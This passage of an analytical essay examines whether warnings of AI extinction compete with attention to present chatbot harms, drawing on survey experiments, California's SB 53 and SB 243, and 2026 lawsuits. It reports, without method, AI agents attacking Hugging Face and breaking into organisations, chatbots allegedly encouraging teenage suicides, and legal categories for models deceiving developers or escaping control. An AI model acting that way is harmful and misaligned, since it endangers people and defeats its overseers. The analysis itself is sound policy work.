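|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Maria will die | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| B: a coin decides which of them dies | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| C: each faces a separate 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| D: one coin decides for both | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.8 | 1.5 |

When *b* is 1.6, the common risk ranks best of the four. On a larger scale, the same attitude would lead someone to prefer a 1% chance of extinction to the certain deaths of 80 million people, which is a startling result for a principle motivated by fairness. When *b* is 3, the common risk ranks worst. If *b* were 2, all four would score 1, which is why counting expected deaths can't promote either fairness or the avoidance of catastrophes.

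The table also shows a weakness in the method. Patterns A and B always get the same score because one person dies in both, although tossing a coin is obviously fairer than choosing Maria. If we consider each person's risk as well as the number of deaths, we can prefer B because it shares the risk equally. This doesn't commit us to any view about two deaths, since both people never die in B. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out that Keeney assumed individual risks are independent, which limits the relevance of his result to real catastrophes, where they usually aren't. Their paper, *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extends the result to risks that depend on one another.

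*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes equal risks beforehand from equal fates afterward. A coin toss between Maria and Tom gives them equal risks but unequal fates. A risk that would kill both or neither gives them equality of both kinds, and extinction would do the same for all of humanity. This suggests that equality can't be all that matters, since few people would be comforted to know that nobody else would survive either.

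An equal risk can also be unfair. Jeb, the Amish farmer who wanted nothing to do with aeroplanes, would face the same risk of extinction as the owners of an AI company, who might make a fortune if all went well.

It isn't clear how people weigh a certain loss against the chance of a larger one. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) compared the certain death of one unknown person with separate small risks that added up to one expected death. A majority were averse to catastrophe, in the sense that they accepted the certain death to avoid the chance of several. Later research has found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. A choice between one death and perhaps two or three may also be a poor guide to how people would judge the end of humanity. Someone who gives no extra weight to a second or third death might still think that the deaths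 of all eight billion people would be worse than eight billion separate losses.

### Why warnings of extinction may move people less

Warnings that AI could kill everyone may, for several reasons, have less force than a cry for help from someone trapped in a well, even if everyone is a known person in danger.

The most familiar explanation is that readers of the 2023 sentence learn that everybody is in danger but don't picture anyone. Large retests of the charity experiments have weakened this explanation. But if people who offer no more for eight children than for one treat warnings the same way, raising the number of possible deaths from a million to eight billion may hardly change their response. People can still picture themselves and their families, so someone trying to alarm them about extinction could reasonably begin there.

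Extinction would also leave nobody to compare the victims with. Much of our sympathy for an unlucky person depends on seeing that others were spared. The miner is underground while the rest of us are at home, and Alice is in much greater danger than her friends. When everyone shares a risk, nobody is worse off than anyone else, and after an extinction there would be no bereaved parents to give evidence. But extinction would kill 100% of the group, which should increase concern if Jenni and Loewenstein were right that people care more when a larger proportion of a group is at risk.

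The lack of a past case may matter more. Humans have never gone extinct, and a town that lives under a pattern D danger can go fifty years without a death. Hendrycks made a similar point in the 2023 press release: "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19." A near miss can partly substitute for a past case. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a small example of what a more capable swarm might do, but he also saw that people could dismiss it because nobody was hurt.

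In September 2026 a named person who gave a warning, rather than a named victim, seemed to attract attention to the danger. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that safety concerns had "gone mainstream" after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted about it. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reported that, days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A resignation gives journalists a person to write about and shows that the person believes the warning enough to give up a job. But this is only one case, and interest might have grown without Coxon, because AI agents had broken into several organisations that summer and OpenAI had just released a much more capable model.

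### Perhaps people just doubt it

People may also respond weakly to these warnings because they think the disaster is very unlikely. For someone with fifty years left to live, a 1% risk of death shortens expected life by six months, while the painkiller's one-in-a-million risk shortens it by 26 minutes. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is as small as the painkiller's has no obvious reason to respond strongly. A weak response from someone who puts it at 1% is odd, and might be explained by the lack of an identifiable victim or a past case.

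Neither the one-sentence 2023 statement nor the employees' letter gives a probability of extinction, so readers have to estimate it themselves. The 2023 press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. The poll shows that the idea of danger was already widespread, but a respondent could agree while putting the chance of extinction at 50% or at one in ten thousand.

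Those who give the warnings can also add to the doubt. Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". This is sensible to tell people who can make those choices, because it gives them a reason to act. Other readers may conclude that the danger is already small, or that a company that keeps building AI can't believe it is large. Amodei acknowledges in the first essay that critics have accused Anthropic of hype.

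Someone can also believe the warning but do nothing, because one person can't do much about the pace of AI research. A weak response for this reason would look the same to a pollster as disbelief or indifference, but it needs a different remedy.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers might tell all participants that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then describe the catastrophe to half of them in general terms and to the other half through its effects on one family. They would then ask everyone how likely they think the catastrophe is, how much it worries them and what they would do about it. If the family's story increased worry without changing the estimates, the lack of a particular victim would be at least part of the problem. If it also raised the estimates, the story would work partly by making the danger seem real.

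It would be a mistake to replace the imagined family with a real one that had lost a child after conversations with a chatbot. The real story might well move people more than an abstract warning, but it would describe a different danger, one that has already killed someone and that a law on chatbots might prevent. Researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding to the victim, to the proof that the harm is possible, or to the fact that someone could act to prevent it.

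## The headline experiments: do AI worries compete for attention?

A common accusation among people who worry about AI is that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The reverse accusation is that present harms, especially when journalists can name a victim, draw attention away from warnings of catastrophe. If either were true, someone who feared both dangers would have a reason to keep quiet about one of them.

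### The two accusations

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to disagree with it. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial's two main complaints are that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which helps technology companies and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that companies can use distant dangers to look responsible while avoiding questions about the products they sell now.

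A UK House of Lords committee has made the accusation too. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Its examples of near-term risks included cyberattacks and terrorist content.

Few of the critics explain how the distraction would work. Blake Richards and three co-authors did in the magazine Noema in 2023, arguing that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. They were mainly worried about dangers outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics, but the argument applies equally well to biased software. It is probably the best version of the accusation, because it could be true even if nobody stopped caring about bias, as long as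 editors and officials turned their attention to whatever others were discussing.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any of this has happened. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives also strongly influence policy on tobacco and energy, where they have usually played risks down. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper isn't neutral. But Swoboda and colleagues do concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

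The reverse accusation seems to have fewer defenders, who make it mostly in online discussions among people who fear extinction. Some of them say that narrow fixes for present harms absorb money and talent that could have gone into keeping advanced AI under control. Others say that American officials came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias, and then stopped listening to anyone who used it. This second complaint describes officials who disliked one cause and confused the other with it, which isn't really crowding out because they had not run out of attention.

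### A finite pool of worry

The idea that one worry can displace another predates the dispute about AI. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern for the environment falls when other problems become more pressing. Some early evidence supported her. Argentine farmers who worried more about the climate tended to worry less about politics, and after the 2008 recession more people in Britain and the United States doubted that climate change was real or serious.

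The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test of the hypothesis, and the results mostly went against it. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change was real rose very slightly. When asked about the biggest threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

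The Australian wildfires and the school strikes came between the two surveys and might have hidden a fall in concern about climate change. But people who had heard about these events changed their views no differently from people who hadn't. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. That would also explain why the recession had a larger effect ten years earlier, when fewer people had settled opinions.

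Results from other countries are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, list a small fall in concern in Norway and a rise across several other European countries. They also describe work by Sisco and colleagues, who distinguished a finite pool of worry from a finite pool of attention and found that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic, while worry often held steady and sometimes increased.

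Evensen and colleagues found the same split: people tweeted less about climate change, but most people's opinions hardly changed. Among almost 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of the total. If they had displaced all other subjects equally, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%. So the pandemic seems to have displaced climate change in particular, either because the same people tweet about both or because lockdown stopped the protests they had been tweeting about.

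Other concerns may reduce support for action more easily than they reduce worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek report an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans who read about climate change together with COVID-19 or Russian aggression were less willing to support climate policies than those who read about climate change alone. But in another experiment, the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

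AI differs from these cases because both dangers come from the same technology. Someone who hears that a chatbot has harmed a child may find it easier to believe that a more powerful system could harm millions. Psychologists call this spread of worry from one danger to another affect generalisation, and *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* treats it as a competing hypothesis to the finite pool. There is some evidence for it even between unrelated dangers. In a survey reported in *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, people's emotional reactions to the pandemic correlated with how they saw the risks of climate change, though the correlation could also arise because some people worry more about everything.

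### What the extinction headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common accusation in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

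Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read only about AI's present harms, and a third only about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

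Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, the researchers asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one, which they called capability. They later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact if the harm occurred. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

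The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
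| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Six of the seven changes in those ratings were increases, although only the one in the first study was clearly more than chance. If there is any effect, it looks more like worry spreading from one danger to the other.

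The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment. This is some evidence for distraction. But in the third study, a larger sample answered the same question, and the change was small and in the other direction. The second study was also the only one with British participants, who may have reacted differently, though the article doesn't give their results separately.

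The third study found no effect, and it was large enough for that to be informative. Its results, worked back from the p-values, are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points out of ten in either the rated likelihood or the rated impact of present harms. These experiments therefore give little support to an employee of an AI company who says nothing about extinction for fear of distracting people from the victims of chatbots.

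Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says people were "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three main questions measured worry. Participants may simply have judged a catastrophe less probable, which is reasonable when some of the present harms have already happened.

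In the third study, people rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same. Many of them probably gave a high score to anything serious, and a scale that stops at ten left no room to rate the end of humanity higher. It is less likely that they thought it mattered only about as much as biased software. The students who offered no more for eight sick children than for one were similarly indifferent to scale.

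### What about the headlines on present harms?

Testing the reverse accusation requires comparing people who read about present harms with people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, and their chart for the third study shows how each rated existential risks. But the article's text gives no effect size or significance test for this comparison, so the claim in its title addresses only one of the two accusations. The researchers have put their data online, and anyone could run the test.

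The answer could be different for worries about extinction. Most participants had probably heard about job losses and misinformation long before the experiment, so those worries may have been as settled as British opinion on the climate. Opinions about extinction may be easier to change. News about present harms could distract people from the subject, or it could make a catastrophe more believable by showing that AI companies lose control of their products.

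Both comparisons are also limited because each participant read about only one kind of danger, so nobody had to choose what to read. An editor who runs a story about extinction uses space that could have gone to one about present harms, so a closer test of distraction would compare the participants who read about extinction with those who read about present harms. If headlines about bias raise concern about bias and headlines about extinction leave it unchanged, readers who see the extinction headlines will be less concerned about bias than if they had seen the bias headlines, even though worry about extinction has not displaced worry about bias.

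Reading five headlines once is also a weak imitation of following the news for months. Rating something on a scale requires no sacrifice, unlike giving money or an evening to a campaign. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi did ask about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but the article doesn't report the answers in its text. Hoes's own summary is more careful than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present ones.

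The data are also from 2024, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. Either event could have changed how worry about one danger affects worry about the other, because the shooting gave present harms named victims and people who fear a catastrophe can now point to the attack as an actual event.

### When people have to choose

Campaigners have compared AI worries more directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The purpose was to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

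Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that reminders of death make people defensive and that few people have any personal experience to connect with an AI takeover.

This shows which messages people prefer, but not whether worry about one AI risk crowds out worry about another. Participants had to reject one message for every message they chose, so someone who would sign petitions about both jobs and extinction couldn't show it. The scores also depend on a handful of sentences. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill enormous numbers of people, did noticeably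 better than those about existential risk, so participants may have disliked the abstraction of existential risk more than its scale.

A survey of AI researchers has a similar limitation. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it wasn't among the ten most common concerns. Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype. But a researcher who worries most about misinformation could still put the chance of extinction at 5% and think that far too high.

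Trippenbach and colleagues disagree with the reverse accusation, that attention to AI's present harms distracts from the risk of extinction. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the international summit that followed. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine. On this view, the death of one identified person raised public interest in regulation after warnings about everyone had failed to, and they believe public anger about such deaths can create demand for laws that also reduce the larger danger.

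The paper's lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on both kinds of AI risk, so the argument is partly a strategy. The rise in searches does suggest that present harms can draw people to the subject, but it doesn't show what those people wanted. A parent horrified by Raine's death might campaign for age limits on chatbots and stop once they were in place. The message test didn't track whether people moved from one concern to the other.

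A little evidence suggests that the larger concern persists. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people said they were worried about losing control of AI in polls from 2023 and 2025, while some polls found growing concern about deepfakes and jobs. If people had a finite pool of worry, the 60% figure should have fallen. But these polls didn't follow the same people, and warnings from AI scientists over those two years may have kept the figure from falling.

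### Competition for space and time

A person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a newspaper can give both the same prominence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the headline experiments count against the simple claim that one AI worry distracts individuals from another, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

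The best example is probably the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since a climate summit doesn't spend much time on the loss of local habitats either, but people who had hoped to talk to ministers about bias that week still lost out.

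Money doesn't show the same pattern. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for organisations that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after heavy news coverage of extinction that spring, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

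These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but they can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT appeared, so a cause could gain money and still receive less than it otherwise would have. The search data that Swoboda and colleagues cite have the same weakness. Greater interest in extinction went with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and most other topics showed no clear effect.

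The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said openly that he had been wrong, though he had abandoned the argument more than a year earlier. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks neither has occurred. In his view, safety campaigners and bias campaigners have often helped each other since 2023, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

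The executive order on AI that President Biden issued that October fits Narayanan's view, since it dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. A president can lengthen such an order to cover another concern, but a bill needs a sponsor, hearings and a vote, which take time that legislators could spend on something else.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence that fear of extinction hasn't taken over politics. The same events don't show the reverse, that present harms draw attention away from catastrophic risk, even though only the bills on present harms became law. Legislators also passed the bill Newsom vetoed, and his stated objections had nothing to do with deepfakes taking up his attention. He said that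 the bill might burden companies and hold back innovation, and that it ignored the dangers of smaller models.

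## California's 2025 laws on chatbots and on catastrophic AI risk

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after that veto, Newsom signed a weaker law on catastrophic AI risk, Senate Bill 53. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which are programs that people talk to for company. The legislature had passed the two bills within days of each other. Bereaved parents had pushed for the chatbot law, whereas nobody could name a victim of the disasters that SB 53 covers. If identified victims crowd out action on catastrophic AI risk, we should see some sign of it in how these two bills fared.

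### How two deaths reached the legislature

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The public learned about the chatbot only in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and newspapers covered the story. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia testified for it in Sacramento.

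Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. SB 243 had been introduced seven months before the lawsuit, so Raine's death can't have prompted it, but the lawsuit made headlines two weeks before the final votes. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. On 16 September, before Newsom signed the bill, Garcia and Raine's father told a US Senate subcommittee about their sons. A week later, Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had discussed the Raines' lawsuit with Sam Altman.

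SB 243 requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading SB 243*, 2025). Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring the user to a crisis service. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

Someone who tells a chatbot about wanting to die is an identified victim, even if the company knows only an account name. The law makes the company refer that person to help, but not warn a parent, a doctor or the police. OpenAI has told a court that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so it is doubtful that a referral would have saved him. There is a case for requiring only referrals, since some teenagers are in danger partly because of their parents, and others would stop confiding in a chatbot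 that might report them. But even if Garcia's son had been in California under this law, she would have had no right to a warning.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, was much stricter than SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the Assembly vote was 41 to 9.

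Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by use. It would have imposed strict rules on a large model doing something trivial but might have imposed none on a small one making medical decisions. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Governor Newsom did not give the absence of victims as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Still, Padilla could offer a child's death as evidence, while Wiener had to argue from what a model might one day do.

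After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law and calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

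- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Nobody has to identify the 50 people who would be harmed, so a company can't defend its silence as Alameda County did, by pointing out that the potential victims were a large, undefined group.

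But a catastrophe under SB 53 must be a "single incident". If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 100 teenagers in 100 different homes, that would not qualify, even though twice as many people had died as the law requires. In the terms of the town of 1,000 people, SB 243 deals with separate risks (pattern C) and SB 53 with something much closer to a common risk (pattern D). California has addressed the common risk, which Lipsitch and colleagues might have expected it to neglect, but it has been gentler with the companies there. A user whom a chatbot harms can sue under SB 243 for at least $1,000 per violation. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a company that fails to report, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law, and smaller developers face no penalty.

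Neither law would have required OpenAI to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. SB 243 deals with suicide and self-harm by a chatbot's users, not with threats to other people, such as the Tumbler Ridge victims. A conversation about gun violence meets none of the conditions in SB 53, and there were too few victims for that law to apply.

### A warning to the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California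 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

There are four kinds of critical safety incident, and most of them require somebody to have come to harm:

| Incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, the files that make up a model | Yes, death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
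| A catastrophic risk that comes true | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | No, but the deception must show a higher catastrophic risk |

So a company doesn't need to know who will be hurt, but it usually doesn't have to report anything until someone has been hurt. Apart from reports of deception, the summaries of risk assessments are the only part of the system that provides a warning before harm occurs.

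This problem became obvious within months. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wiener called the omission a mistake. Although nobody was hurt, a law intended to give early warning ought to cover near misses.

The deadline has a similar weakness, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI noticed the attack only days after it happened, and a company that monitored its models less closely might never have had to report anything. That August, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would also remove developers' incentive to avoid monitoring.

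The public learns much less than the state does. Large developers must publish a description of how they manage catastrophic risks, and every new model needs a public report. But incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office will publish only an anonymized yearly overview, starting in 2027.

Some secrecy is sensible. A detailed account of how a model helped someone make a virus would help the next person who wanted to try, and ordinary people can do nothing about a flaw in a company's computer systems. Reporting to officials also avoids much of the dilution that worried the judges in *Thompson*, because one office reads the reports instead of millions of families. But unlike a dam inspector, who can order repairs, the Office has no power under SB 53 to stop a company from training or releasing a model. And if the public never hears about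 a danger, voters can't push for the Office to have that power.

SB 53 also protects some employees who speak up. If an employee whose job is to manage safety incidents tells the authorities about a catastrophic risk, the company may not retaliate, and the employee can sue if it does. The technician who feared losing a job and a home would have less to fear, at least on a safety team. A programmer who came across the same danger by accident would not have this protection.

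### Did the chatbot deaths crowd out the larger danger?

The legislature passed SB 53, and Newsom signed it before the chatbot bill. This counts against the idea that the deaths of Setzer and Raine completely crowded out concern about catastrophic risk, though legislators might still have weakened SB 53 because their attention was elsewhere.

The dates make that an unlikely explanation for most of the weakening. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about three weeks before Garcia's lawsuit made her son's death widely known. The experts who recommended transparency instead of liability reported two months before the Raines sued. By the time both boys were in the news, Wiener had given up the strictest parts of the 2024 bill.

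One late change to SB 53 fits the timing. Until September 2025, the bill would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement about ten days after the Raines filed their suit. But SB 243 also lost a requirement for outside audits, along with a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking. It would be odd if attention to teenagers' deaths had weakened the law about teenagers in the same way as the law about catastrophes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the changes to SB 53 to lobbying by technology companies, which is a simpler explanation.

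Newsom's decisions also suggest this. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed a tougher bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm them. He feared that the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

| | Stricter bill | Milder bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children | AB 1064: vetoed in October 2025 | SB 243: signed in October 2025 |
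| Catastrophic AI risk | SB 1047: vetoed in September 2024 | SB 53: signed in September 2025 |

In these four cases, how much a bill demanded of companies perfectly predicts whether it became law, and whether it had identified victims doesn't predict this at all. Four bills are a small sample, and one governor decided them all. Still, the veto of AB 1064 counts against the view that a named child makes a strong law easy to pass.

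None of this shows what would have happened if Setzer and Raine had lived. Perhaps Wiener would have kept the audits, or perhaps SB 53 would have failed because fewer people were worried about AI. California may also be a poor place to look for crowding out. Its legislators send the governor around a thousand bills a year, so one bill rarely displaces another, and these two bills had different authors. The US Congress passes far fewer laws, and a hearing on chatbots there might well take time from a hearing on catastrophic risk.

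New York offers a little more evidence. It adopted rules for companion chatbots in 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025) and later adopted a law on catastrophic AI risk too. In California, proposals on both subjects continued in 2026. OpenAI and Wiener discussed the gaps in SB 53, and the Senate Judiciary Committee considered a bill that would have extended SB 243 by requiring operators to keep sexually explicit chatbot content away from minors.

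### Lawsuits that begin with children and end with a halt

Identified victims might even help those who warn of catastrophe, as several lawsuits of 2026 suggest. Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight more states sued over harm to users, including teenagers. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), these states also want to bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself, unless the company can ensure that it is aligned with human values. That demand has much more to do with losing control of AI than with chatbots harming teenagers.

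A month later, four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. One of the groups, Heat Initiative, is best known for campaigning for children's online safety. The groups' complaint quotes company leaders saying that AI could destroy civilisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

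The states may have joined the two concerns because consumer protection law is about people whom a company has misled or harmed, and the states can point to such people. A state that went to court with only a prediction of disaster might not get far. On this account, the teenagers give the states a case, which they then use to ask for something larger.

But the larger demands all came after the attack on Hugging Face, and Florida added its own three months after suing. The attack may have done more than the children's cases to persuade the states that advanced models needed restricting, and those cases may only have provided a lawsuit in which to demand limits. Officials have also acted when no one had been injured. In August fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, and in November Bonta sued the company, calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put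 growth before safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Demands are also easy to make in court, and a judge could order better protection for children but refuse everything else.

British Columbia's lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge is harder to interpret. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that suing in California might lead to wider changes in AI safety, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Sharma has also cited AI leaders' own calls for a slowdown. This shows that someone speaking for identified victims can also take the larger danger seriously. But Sharma was using the leaders' warnings to support a case about eight people who had already died. The suit also came nine days after Amodei's essay, when almost anyone talking about AI in public might have mentioned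 a slowdown.
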